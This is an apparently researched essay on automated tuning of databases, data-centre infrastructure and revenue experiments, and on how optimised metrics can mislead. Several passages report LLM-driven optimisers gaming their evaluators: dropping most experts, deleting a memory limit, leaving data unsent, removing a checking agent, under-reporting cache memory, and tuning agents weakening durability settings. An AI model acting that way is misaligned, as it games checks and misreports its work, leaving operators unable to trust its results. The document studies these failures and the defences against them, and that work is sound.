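Suppose a good configuration finishes the recording with a DB Time of 10,000 seconds, while a bad one completes 40% of it before the cut-off and records 8,000. The loop would select the bad one because its DB Time is lower. The researchers corrected for this by dividing DB Time by the share of transactions completed, which turns 8,000 into 20,000. The correction assumes that the rest of the recording would have run much like the completed part. It affected the random sampler most, which had 32.4% of its runs cut off, compared with 1.8%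 for the Gaussian process.

Some configurations failed completely. Oracle failed to start if a memory setting exceeded the machine's capacity, or sometimes started and then crashed because it allocated memory for its cache gradually. The researchers assigned every failed run a DB Time twice the worst seen so far. If OtterTune had ignored these runs, it would not have learned to avoid such settings, and using their partial measurements might have made a crash look like a fast run.

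They also noticed that performance fell at the same time every evening, when Oracle ran a daily maintenance task that gathers statistics about the data to help its query planner. They switched the task off for the experiments, which was reasonable because they restored the data after every iteration and the statistics could not go out of date. But a working database needs the task, and the scores don't show how well a configuration performs while the task is running. If a tuner could switch off maintenance on a live system, the system would speed up at first and slow down later as the statistics went out of date.

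### TPC-C and benchmark specials

Most tuning studies use an artificial workload instead of a recorded one, often TPC-C, a benchmark from the early 1990s that imitates a company processing orders. Van Aken and colleagues found that TPC-C differed greatly from the bank's workload. TPC-C has nine tables, while the bank's database had 453 that contained data. Writes make up 46% of TPC-C's queries but only about 10% of the bank's. More than half of the bank's data consisted of large objects. Oracle has a separate cache for these, and one of the three most important knobs controlled it.

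TPC-C also leaves a tuner little room to improve on the manual's advice. On several versions of MySQL and PostgreSQL, setting just the cache size and log size according to the manual gave 75% to 95% of the throughput that the machine-learning methods achieved. On PostgreSQL 12.3, for example, these two settings raised throughput from 996 to 1,929 transactions per second, and the best machine-tuned configuration reached 2,134. A tuner that doubles the default throughput on TPC-C may therefore perform little better than the manual's settings.

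A configuration that suits one workload can harm another. Lin and colleagues found a configuration that raised throughput by 35.2% on a read-heavy version of TPC-C, lowered it by 4.3% on a write-heavy version, and made performance up to 18.6% worse on TPC-H, a benchmark of long analytical queries. At the bank, the best setting for one file-access knob was the opposite of the best setting for TPC-C.

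The *TPC Benchmark C* specification, published by the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC, 2010), similarly advises against extrapolating results to other environments. The trade publication IT Jungle adds that TPC-C, unlike the later TPC-E, did not check referential integrity, the rule that a record may refer only to records that exist. It also notes that large machines needed far more disk capacity for the test than real servers have.

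The specification bans "benchmark specials", which it defines as implementations "that improve benchmark results but not real-world performance or pricing". To identify one, reviewers consider whether the vendor documents and supports the feature, whether customers use it, and whether it takes special advantage of the benchmark's limited nature. A clear preponderance of evidence is enough. The GPU kernel that skipped its work when it recognised the test dimensions would plainly break this rule.

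The rule grew out of a dispute in the early 1990s over Oracle7 and TPC-A, a simpler benchmark. Several computer makers had published results using an Oracle7 mode called discrete transactions. Tech Monitor reported that the research firm Standish Group accused Oracle of bypassing many of its integrity features in this mode and keeping only those needed to run the test, and that Oracle in turn accused Standish of defamation and trade libel.

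Hal Berenson, a database engineer at the rival Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), joined the argument in the post *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article* (1993). He thought the mode was so restrictive that few Oracle customers could use it, but he called the judgement of what counts as a benchmark special "very subjective" and asked how a vendor could ever prove its innocence. In *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007), he recalled that the affair led DEC to push for the rule. DEC's own database also had features inspired by the benchmarks, but DEC had required each to be useful to some real application.

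A script cannot apply a rule that depends on what people would plausibly use. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) compares benchmarks to laws, which need police and judges as well as good drafting. The official TPC-C rules include durability requirements and an auditor's checklist. But researchers who borrow the workload for a tuning experiment usually run only its transactions, so a configuration that gives up durability can still score well.

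### Tuning a live database safely

A tuner that works on a copy of the database can try bad configurations without affecting users, but the copy costs money and its workload may be out of date. In *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022) took configurations that two offline tuners had found for TPC-C and applied them to a workload whose mix of transactions gradually changed. After 75 minutes, those configurations performed worse than the default.

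Tuning the live database avoids this problem but exposes users to every bad configuration the tuner tries. During the search on TPC-C, 50% to 70% of the two tuners' recommendations were worse than the default, and the system hung twice when a configuration allocated more memory than the machine had.

#### SafeOpt

SafeOpt is a search method that tries to avoid bad trials. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes its use in tuning the controller of a small drone, which a bad trial could crash. It works as follows:

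1. The operators supply at least one safe configuration and a threshold below which performance must not fall.
2. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the performance of every candidate.
3. It treats a candidate as safe if the lower bound is above the threshold.
4. Among the safe candidates, it finds those that might be the best and those whose results might show that further candidates are safe.
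5. It tests the most uncertain of these, updates the model and repeats.

Suppose a database handles about 1,000 transactions per second with a 4 GB cache, and the operators set the threshold at 950:

| Cache size | Predicted transactions per second | Safe to try? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 990 to 1,010 | Yes |
| 6 GB | 970 to 1,170 | Yes |
| 12 GB | 700 to 1,500 | No |

A tuner that went by the upper bound would try 12 GB at once, whereas SafeOpt tries 6 GB. A good result there might raise the lower bound for 8 GB above 950, so the search would move outwards in small steps. It may never reach 12 GB if it cannot establish that the sizes in between are safe. SafeOpt also depends on the model's bounds, which can be wrong if performance drops suddenly between two similar settings.

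#### OnlineTune

OnlineTune, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, adapts this approach to databases with dozens of knobs and a changing workload. It starts by measuring the default configuration, whose performance becomes the threshold. By default, it then repeats these steps every three minutes:

1. It summarises the current queries and data.
2. It selects a model fitted to earlier measurements under similar conditions.
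3. It considers only configurations in a region around the best one found so far. The region grows after a run of successes.
4. It keeps the candidates whose lower bound is above the threshold and discards any that break rules written by database experts. It can relax a rule that seems to exclude good configurations.
5. It picks either the most promising remaining candidate or one near the edge of what it considers safe.
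6. It applies that configuration to the live database, measures the result and updates the model.

Compared with existing methods, OnlineTune improved cumulative performance by 14.4% to 165.3% and made 91.0% to 99.5% fewer unsafe recommendations, but it still made some. A tuner that makes a recommendation every three minutes makes 480 a day. If 60% of an older tuner's recommendations were unsafe, that would be 288 a day, and reductions of this size would leave about 1 to 26.

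"Safe" here means only that the database performs no worse than it would with the default configuration. Turning off the flush at commit therefore counts as safe, because it makes the database faster. To prevent this, someone would have to write a rule against it or leave the setting out of the search.

Later versions of SafeOpt, including the one in *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022), model constraints separately from the objective. Operators could use this to limit memory use or the slowest response times. It would not protect durability, because the model learns from measurements, and those from an ordinary run don't show whether data would survive a crash.

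### Configurations that fail on other machines

A configuration can also test well and then perform badly on an apparently identical machine. In *TUNA*, Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis (2025) tuned PostgreSQL for TPC-C in 30 separate runs, each on its own virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud. They then tried each run's best configuration on ten new machines of the same type. Thirteen of the 30 configurations were unstable, and some lost more than 70% of their performance. The abstract gives a higher proportion, with up to 63.3% of the best configurations able to lose 30% or more.

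Tests of the machines' disks and processors found nothing unusual. The researchers traced the problem to PostgreSQL's query planner, which estimates how long each way of running a query will take and picks the fastest. For one query, the two best plans had almost equal estimates, but one took about a hundred times as long to run. Under some configurations, tiny differences between machines were enough to make the planner choose the slow plan. Repeating the test on the original machine could have missed this, because the planner always chose the fast plan on machines that performed well.

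Ordinary noise also slows the search. When the researchers added random errors of 5% to a tuner's scores, the tuner needed 100 trials to reach the performance it had reached in 40 without the errors.

Their system, TUNA, tests a new configuration on one machine, promising ones on a few more, and the best on ten. For each configuration it calculates

relative range = (highest score − lowest score) / average score.

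If the relative range of a configuration's scores exceeds 30%, TUNA treats the configuration as unstable and halves its score. Scores of 450, 500 and 530 have a relative range of 16.2%, which is acceptable. For a stable configuration, TUNA uses measurements of each machine's activity to remove some of the noise, then gives the optimiser the worst of the adjusted scores. The researchers chose ten machines because, in their data, that number gave a 95% chance of detecting every unstable configuration in a tuning run.

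On one of Microsoft's production workloads, TUNA's configurations had 46.8% lower latency than those from tuning on a single machine, and their latency varied 61.2% less. TUNA therefore makes it more likely that a score will hold in use, at least across machines of one type. It does not protect durability, since a database that never flushes its log could be fast on all ten machines.

### Language-model agents

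The tuning agents of 2026 use language models to interpret measurements, read documentation or code, and decide what to change. *AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2027), a paper prepared for next year's volume of a database journal, reports the largest gains. Its agent diagnoses what is slowing the database down and adjusts both database and operating system settings. On eight workloads, it beat the best of four rival tuners by an average of 118.1%.

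Except on TPC-H, these percentages are gains in transactions per second divided by 95th-percentile response time, so doubling throughput and halving response time would quadruple the score. The largest gain, 337.7%, could come from improving each by a factor of about 2.1.

That gain was on a write-only workload, where relaxing the flush would help most. When the agent diagnoses pressure from flushing the log, the knobs it may adjust include `innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit`, which OtterTune bars. A separate program checks each proposal and rejects "known dangerous parameters", but Yang and colleagues do not list them or report whether the winning configurations relaxed flushing. If those configurations did, part of the gain would have come from accepting a greater risk of losing data.

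The checks do prevent some side effects. In one case, the agent proposed weakening the isolation between simultaneous transactions, and the checking program rejected this because it would have changed the meaning of the benchmark's transactions. In another, the agent set PostgreSQL's `wal_level` to `minimal`. At that level, the log lacks the information PostgreSQL needs to maintain a replica or bring an old backup up to date. The recovery component reversed the change, but only because it conflicted with another replication setting and PostgreSQL would not start. If the agent had also changed that setting, the database might have started and run without this information in its log.

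The other systems mostly define a good or safe configuration by its performance. Lin and colleagues call a range of values safe if it doesn't cause a crash or reduce throughput by more than half. They do not describe checking durability. With their system's guidance, an existing tuner beat PostgreSQL's default configuration by up to 35.2%, compared with 33.6% on the same workload without the guidance.

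In *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present SysInsight, which uses agents to read the database's source code and work out what each knob does. It found configurations 19.9% better than the next-best tuner's and reached its best one 7.11 times as fast. It turns its findings into rules and gives each a confidence score, the share of past trials in which following the rule improved performance. A rule to stop flushing to disk would probably score highly. In *PLRTune* (2026), a language model screens the knobs before the search and a fixed procedure validates the list, which can include log and checkpoint controls.

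Agents that can also adjust the operating system need a longer list of barred settings. On Linux, for example, turning off a file system's write barriers can lose data in a power cut even if the database flushes at every commit. Operators could supplement the list with a crash test, in which they cut the power to a test machine during a run, restart it and count the confirmed transactions that are missing. Stopping only the database program would not be enough, because the operating system would still write its data to disk. A crash test would quickly reveal a missing flush, but many tests could miss the damage that `full_page_writes` prevents, which occurs only if the power fails partway through writing a page. Operators would therefore still have to bar changes to that setting.

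## Infrastructure configuration

A data centre runs many programs that allocate its machines and energy. A scheduler decides which machine runs each job, a load balancer spreads work over servers, an autoscaler adds and removes capacity, and a controller runs the cooling. Their metrics are cost, latency, energy and utilisation (the share of capacity in use), which operators can read from a bill or a meter. Conventional tuners adjust the settings of these programs, as they do with databases. Language models can now also rewrite the programs' decision rules.

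### Why systems performance suits automated search

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, give four reasons for optimising such programs automatically. People can measure an improvement by running the old and new versions on the same workload. They can easily check that the new version still works, for example that a load balancer schedules every task. The code that needs changing is usually short enough to read. Finally, researchers often have simulators, which let them run each trial with few resources.

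The group tried three open-source optimisers (OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve) on ten research problems. In each case, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro proposed programs for up to 100 rounds. A search took one to eight hours and cost at most $30, not counting the hours or days that people spent setting up the problem. These are the headline results:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Repair faulty network measurements | Repair score 11.8% higher than the published method's |
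| Copy data between clouds cheaply | No improvement on the published method |
| Balance load across GPUs | Same balance, computed 13 times as fast |
| Place language models on GPUs | About 20% better than the published method |
| Reorder tables so that a model can reuse earlier work | Similar reuse, computed 3.9 times as fast |
| Schedule database transactions | 60% better than a greedy method, if the whole batch is known in advance |
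| Run jobs on spare machines in one region | Savings 7% higher on average |
| Run jobs on spare machines in several regions | Cost 26% lower than with a single-region method |
| Improve a team of AI agents | 7% improvement on a programming test |
| Control network congestion | Queues 49% shorter, similar throughput |

The average results are less impressive. The group ran each of the six combinations of two models and three optimisers three times per task. On average, no combination matched the human baseline on the cloud-copying or agent-team task, and only GEPA beat the published policy on the single-region task.

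That task still shows how well a computable metric can work. Cloud providers sell spare machines at 60% to 90% below the normal price but can take them back at any time. The metric is the cost of finishing a job, and the obvious side effect of reducing it is a missed deadline. Cheng and colleagues accepted a policy only if it met every deadline. Without this constraint, the cheapest policy would be never to run the job. The best policy estimated how long spare machines tended to last and switched to normal ones when little time remained.

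### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule

Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processor cores are idle, no other job fits and the idle cores are stranded. Google used AlphaEvolve to find a rule that strands less capacity. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine

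score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 GB of memory. On a machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 cores and 80 GB free, m is only 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The job would leave that machine with 2 cores and 72 GB free, and later jobs might never use most of the memory. The sum of the formula's last two terms is smallest when c equals m, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use equal fractions of the free cores and memory.

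Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. In a fleet of a million identical machines, that would be 7,000 machines.

All three premises of the safety argument have support here. The metric, stranded capacity, is what Google wanted to reduce. Borg first rules out machines that can't run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not put a job where it doesn't fit. Google searched for the rule using a simulator built from past workloads, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measured the saving again after deployment. Engineers could also read the whole rule, which is a single formula.

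Google has since used AlphaEvolve on its Spanner database. According to InfoQ (2026), this cut by 20% the extra disk writing caused by reorganising stored data. The same article quotes JetBrains, a maker of programming tools: "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

### Programs that scored well by doing less

Several of the Berkeley group's candidates raised their scores by leaving out part of the task. One was a load balancer for a mixture-of-experts model, a language model that sends each piece of text to only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Heavily used experts can overload a GPU, so the load balancer copies them and spreads the copies across GPUs. The metric combined running time with a balance score, the average load per GPU divided by the highest. The candidate achieved a high balance score by giving 97% of the experts zero weight.

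This violated the assumption of metric validity. An even load indicates a good arrangement only if the arrangement includes every expert, and the evaluator had no such requirement. Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem by requiring at least one copy of each expert.

Another candidate had to place language models on shared GPUs without exceeding the GPUs' memory. It rewrote the whole program and left out the variable that held the memory limit. The new program caught the resulting error and continued, so the limit no longer applied. The metric compared each GPU's demand with its free memory and relied on that limit to prevent a side effect. A placement that exceeds a GPU's memory would also fail on real hardware, so the score would not reflect performance in use.

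The cloud-copying task produced the largest false gain. The optimiser was supposed to find cheaper routes for sending data from one region to several others, but one candidate left some of the data unsent, which cut the cost by 90%. The cost figure was accurate and the researchers wanted a smaller bill, but the metric did not record the missing data.

In the agent-team task, the score was 1/(1 + number of failures), where the failures included faults in how the agents checked their work. One candidate removed the agent that did the checking. If a team has four failures and three involve checking, this change raises its score from 0.2 to 0.5. But on a set of programming tasks, the version without the checker succeeded only 30% of the time, compared with 40% for the original team and 53% for the best version.

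These failures qualify the claim that correctness is easy to check. Checking that every expert has a copy takes a few lines of code, but someone has to think to include the check. In an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, the Berkeley team called a flawed or incomplete evaluator "the primary cause of flawed solutions".

#### Scoped edits

An optimiser can replace a whole file or make *scoped edits*, which change only the lines inside a marked block. Cheng and colleagues found that whole-file rewrites made reward hacking more frequent and more subtle. With scoped edits, the memory limit can sit outside the block, where the model cannot delete it. In the cloud-copying task, the model can change the function that chooses routes but not the code that ensures all the data is sent.

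Scoped edits limit what the optimiser can change but do not improve the metric. They would not have stopped the load balancer from ignoring most of the experts, because the code inside the editable block set how many copies each expert got. Preventing that failure required a rule about the output.

Restricting edits to one part of a program excludes good designs that require changes elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues advise starting with these scoped edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Before allowing full rewrites, people should remove from the file any code that the optimiser has no reason to change.

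### Noise in a network simulator

The congestion-control task tested whether the optimisers could cope with an unstable evaluation. A congestion controller decides how fast each computer sends data. In the test, ten senders started transmitting to a receiver that was already handling another flow. The simulator varied the senders' starting times at random within 10 milliseconds, so the same program could get different scores.

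GEPA evaluates a candidate fully only if it first beats its parent on a small sample. In this task it rejected 89% to 97% of proposals, and all three of its runs with GPT-5 ended at the original program's score of 69. Most proposals fail in any such loop, so the rejection rate alone does not prove that noise was the cause. ShinkaEvolve draws lessons from early results and passes them to the model, so a few lucky scores could mislead the rest of the search. OpenEvolve, which keeps a varied population of programs, reached an average of 115 with Gemini 3, which shows that improvements were possible.

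Cheng and colleagues recommend scoring each candidate by the median of several runs. The median accounts for random starting times but not for features that every run shares. The best program shortened queues mainly by starting each new sender at a tenth of the maximum link rate. The test had ten new senders, so together they started at the full rate of one link. With fifty senders, the same rule would start them at five times that rate, and with one sender it would leave most of the link idle. The 49% improvement may therefore depend partly on the number of senders in the test.

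In the single-region task, Cheng and colleagues also varied how much feedback the model received. Policies saved 7.7% when the model got only the total cost, 13.0% when it also got the five worst cases, and 10.2% when it got a full breakdown of every case. The researchers attribute the lower savings with the full breakdown to overfitting.

### Cache rules that misreported their memory

When a cache is full, an eviction policy chooses which object to remove. The best policy depends on the workload. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena et al., to appear at EuroSys in April 2027) tested 17 existing policies on recordings of 106 customers' storage traffic, and no policy was the best for even half of the customers. Automated search could in principle write a policy for each customer.

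The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write policies for a cache simulator and compared them with FIFO, which removes the object that entered the cache first. Several of the policies, including the highest-scoring one, declared 16 bytes of records per object but used up to 40. The simulator used the declared figure to check whether another object would fit. These policies therefore stored more than the cache could hold, which raised the share of requests they could answer.

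The false gain shrinks as objects get larger. With 100-byte objects, the policy uses 140 bytes per object but declares 116, so the cache holds about 21% more objects than it should. With 4,000-byte objects, the excess is only 0.6%. The model may simply have made an accounting mistake.

After the researchers corrected the mistake by hand, the best policy still beat FIFO. They also tried giving an AI agent access to the simulator's code, and giving the model a much narrower task in which an existing policy picked eight objects and the model's code chose one of them to remove:

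| What the model could change | Problems found | Best policy's improvement on FIFO |
|---|---|---|
| The whole policy | Several policies under-reported their memory | 1.2% to 13.66%, after correction |
| The simulator's code, through an agent | Four of ten attempts altered counters that are read-only, and one freed the same memory twice | 0.2% to 23% |
| The choice among eight objects picked by LRU | None | 0.05% to 7.76% |
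| The choice among eight objects picked by FIFO | None | 0.01% to 0.19% |

LRU, a standard policy that removes the object unused for longest, improved on FIFO by 0.04% to 7.53% on its own, so the model's code added almost nothing. The tight restriction prevented the errors but also most of the gains. Testing never exposed the memory fault in the agent's code, so a loop that only compiled and ran the candidates would have accepted the code.

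As a compromise, Dwivedula and colleagues' system, Vulcan, has the model write only the decision itself, such as a function that ranks objects for removal, while trusted code gathers statistics and manages memory. The model must use a small language without pointers, recursion or unlimited loops, so every valid program is certain to finish and cannot corrupt memory. On some workloads, the resulting policies halved the share of requests that the cache missed, but the language does not guarantee that a policy will perform well on new traffic.

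### High utilisation and the loss of slack

Idle servers look like waste on a bill, and an optimiser that minimises cost will remove them. Suppose a server can process 100 requests per second and requests arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average response time in seconds is

1 / (capacity − arrival rate).

At 80% utilisation this is 1/(100 − 80), or 50 milliseconds, and at 95% it is 1/(100 − 95), or 200 milliseconds. The same spare capacity determines how quickly the server can clear a backlog:

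| Utilisation | Average response time | Time to clear a backlog of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 ms | 20 seconds |
| 80% | 50 ms | 50 seconds |
| 95% | 200 ms | 200 seconds |
| 99% | 1,000 ms | 1,000 seconds |

Raising utilisation from 80% to 95% lets operators serve the same traffic with about 16% fewer servers. If they also measure response time, they will see that it has quadrupled, but they may not notice how little spare capacity remains. A 10% surge in traffic takes the server at 80% to 88% utilisation and a response time of 83 milliseconds. The server at 95% receives 104.5 requests per second, which is more than it can handle, so its queue grows until the surge ends. A large group of servers that share one queue has shorter waits than this model predicts, but at 95% utilisation it still has only 5% of its capacity to spare.

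#### Metastable failures

In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) described how a temporary overload can become permanent, a pattern they had observed over years of running large systems. A system working normally under high load is in a *vulnerable* state. A trigger, such as a traffic surge or a faulty update, overloads it. The overload creates more work, and this feedback loop keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone.

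*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Interference from a background task cuts its capacity to 600. Requests time out, so clients resend them, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying.

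If each client retries at most once, the load can at most double, so a server with a capacity of 1,000 requests per second will recover once that capacity returns, provided it normally receives fewer than 500. If each client can retry three times, the limit falls to 250. The safe level of utilisation therefore depends on retry settings in the clients' software, which an optimiser cannot account for if it measures only the server. In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue was still full 600 seconds after the extra load had stopped.

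Caches create the same kind of risk. In another example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests per second, and a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the site serve 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. If an optimiser raised the share of requests answered by the cache to 95%, and the operators used the gain to serve 6,000 requests per second, a cache failure would send the database twenty times its capacity.

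Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures studied, and engineers often had to turn away traffic before the system could recover. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to use judgement to classify them.

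An optimiser can push a system into the vulnerable state without lowering any ordinary score, because tests on normal traffic don't include a trigger for the failure. Operators often choose this state because it is efficient, and *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024) argues that it is sometimes impossible to avoid. Operators who can't avoid it need to know how vulnerable their systems are. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing models with simulators to predict when a service is at risk. An evaluator could also interrupt each candidate for a few seconds and reject any that doesn't recover, although a system that survives a short interruption may not survive a longer one.

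Optimisation is not always an established cause of major outages that involve automation. In December 2021, scaling up a service at AWS triggered a hidden software fault and a surge of traffic, and retries prolonged the resulting outage, which lasted 9.3 hours. Scaling up adds capacity, so the outage was not caused by removing too much spare capacity. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes the AWS outage of October 2025, which spread through 141 services, to a race condition in the system that manages network addresses for the DynamoDB database. A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and it can occur whether or not a system is optimising a metric.

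### Constrained optimisers in production

Google's Autopilot reduces waste while taking account of the harm that too little slack can do. Each job on Google's machines has limits on its processor use and memory, and a job that exceeds them may slow down or stop. When people set these limits themselves, they therefore ask for more than they need. Autopilot sets the limits automatically from records of past use (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020). At the time of the paper, the jobs it managed accounted for over 48% of Google's resource usage.

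The stated aim of *Autopilot* is to reduce slack, the difference between a job's limit and its actual use, while minimising the risk that the job runs out of memory or slows down for lack of processor time. Suppose a job normally uses 4 GB but needs 7 GB for a few minutes a day, and its owner has set a limit of 10 GB. An optimiser that minimised only average slack would lower the limit to 4 GB, and the job would fail every day. One that also penalised failures would set the limit above 7 GB.

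Google has applied similar reasoning to whole machines. Tasks on the same machine rarely all peak at once, so a scheduler can promise them more processor time in total than the machine has. In *Take it to the Limit*, Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021) predicted each machine's combined peak and used that to decide how much to promise. On machines running Google's internal workloads, this increased usable processor capacity by 10% to 16%.

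A constraint that depends on prediction can still fail. *Collective Autoscaling for Cloud Microservices* (2021) describes COLA, an autoscaler that minimises cost while trying to keep response times below a target. COLA met the target on 53 of 63 test workloads, where it cost 19.3% less on average than the next cheapest autoscaler, but missed it on the other ten.

Cooling is a harder test because a mistake can damage equipment. Google and DeepMind began in 2016 with a system that recommended changes for people to carry out. Two years later, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that an AI system was controlling the cooling directly. Cooling Post describes how it works:

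1. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. The system picks the actions that minimise energy use within a set of safety constraints.
4. A separate control system at the data centre checks those actions before carrying them out.

MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool* reports that the direct controller improved energy use by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months, as it gathered more data. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the system could avoid actions that would breach the data centre's operating limits. The controller had eight safety mechanisms in all, according to ITOps Times, and operators could take over at any time.

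Autopilot can tolerate an occasional failed job, so it balances that risk against the waste it avoids. The cooling controller treats its safety limits as constraints, so no energy saving can make up for breaking one. The cooling AI can also only propose actions, and a separate system checks whether they are safe to carry out. The model-placement program lacked this protection and could delete its own memory limit.

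## Revenue optimisation

Revenue is close to what a firm wants, and a payment system records it to the cent without anyone's judgement. But a firm usually wants profit over years, while a test measures revenue over days or weeks. Revenue also rises when customers spend money they would have been better off keeping.

These two gaps lead to different failures. Suppose an online shop tests three changes and could somehow learn all their effects, in dollars per customer:

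| Change | Revenue during the test | Shop's profit over two years | Customers' gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster pages | +0.20 | +3 | +2 |
| More ads | +0.70 | −2 | −4 |
| A fee disclosed only at checkout | +2.00 | +5 | −8 |

A loop that optimises only revenue during the test would accept all three changes. The extra ads would lower the shop's profit over two years, so a loop that optimised two-year profit would reject them. But the late fee would rank first on two-year profit, because it benefits the shop at its customers' expense.

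### Measuring revenue with randomised experiments

Online firms usually test a change by showing it to a random group of users while a control group keeps the old version. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes such a test on Microsoft's property site, which earned a fee whenever a visitor clicked through to a partner. The site compared six designs of a search box by average revenue per user, and the best design raised that average by almost 10%.

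When customers are randomly assigned to groups, a difference in average revenue comes from either the change being tested or chance. Chance matters because spending varies so much between customers. Suppose customers spend $2 on average, with a standard deviation of $30. With a million customers in each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 8 cents, or 4% of average spending. The test would detect a 10% gain but could easily miss a 1% gain.

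Large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). If 10,000 tested changes had no effect, about 250 would still show a statistically significant gain at the usual 95% level. Kohavi and colleagues recommend checking the evaluator by constantly running tests in which both groups get the same version. About 5% of these tests should show a significant difference, and a much higher share would point to a fault.

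### The Bing bug

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, aimed mainly to increase its share of searches and its revenue per search. During one experiment, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Those users made over 10% more distinct queries, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

Kohavi and colleagues explain that people who got poor results had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more useful relative to the results. The experiment measured both increases correctly. But people who keep getting poor results eventually switch to another search engine, so a loop that maximised revenue per user would have kept the bug and damaged the business.

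They split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

An experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so it can affect only queries per session and sessions per user. More queries per session may mean people can't find what they want, but more sessions per user suggest they like the service enough to return. Suppose a fault raises queries per session from 2 to 2.3 and lowers sessions per user from 10 to 9.6. Queries per user rise from 20 to about 22, although people are returning less often.

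Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its metric. Kohavi and colleagues advise against optimising revenue per user unless constraints keep measures like this one, which then act as guardrail metrics, from getting worse. A later Bing experiment, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, supports Kohavi and colleagues' explanation. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users at first worked harder to complete the same tasks, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

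### Users who learn to ignore ads

A search engine can also earn more at first by showing more ads. Users may then learn that the ads are rarely useful and stop clicking on them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they separated this learning from the immediate effect of a change:

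1. One group of users sees the new version for several months, while a control group sees the old one.
2. Both groups then see the same version. Any remaining difference in how often they click comes from what they learned earlier.
3. To follow the learning while it happens, the researchers also show the new version to a third group, which they redraw every day from users who normally see the old one. On any given day the first and third groups see the same page, but only the first has long experience of it.

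In each of ten tracked changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Suppose a change increases the number of ads by 10% and eventually makes users 12% less likely to click on each one. If this decline follows such a curve with a time constant of 60 days, revenue is 7% above the baseline after two weeks, about level with it after three months, and eventually 3% below it.

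Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on drove users' learning. Google used these results to halve the number of ads in its mobile search over two years. Hohnhold and O'Brien describe the effect on users and the business as positive but give no revenue figures. Their method also measures only users' reactions, since an experiment that randomises users cannot show how advertisers would respond.

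### Pandora's 21-month experiment

Pandora, an internet radio service, tested how much advertising its listeners would tolerate. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports on almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Pandora assigned nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, to three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with breaks that had one ad, had two ads, or alternated between one and two. A control group with 10% of listeners kept the existing schedule. The number of ads people heard varied less than planned, partly because Pandora did not always have a suitable ad to play.

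| Schedule | Ads heard per hour | Hours of listening in the final month (control = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Three breaks of one ad | 2.7 | 101.8 |
| Control: four breaks, alternating one and two ads | 3.6 | 100.0 |
| Six breaks of two ads | 5.0 | 97.1 |

One extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months before levelling off at about three times its size in the first month or two. Most of the fall came from people listening on fewer days or leaving altogether.

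In the final month of Pandora's experiment, the group with the most ads listened for 3% fewer hours than the control group but still heard about a third more ads in total. If advertisers paid the same price for each ad, revenue would have risen by about a third, although a larger supply of ads might lower the price. The results therefore don't show that more ads lowered Pandora's income. Pandora's agreement with Goli and colleagues did not allow them to publish a full cost-benefit analysis. A short test would have badly underestimated the loss of listeners, but it might still have given the right answer about revenue.

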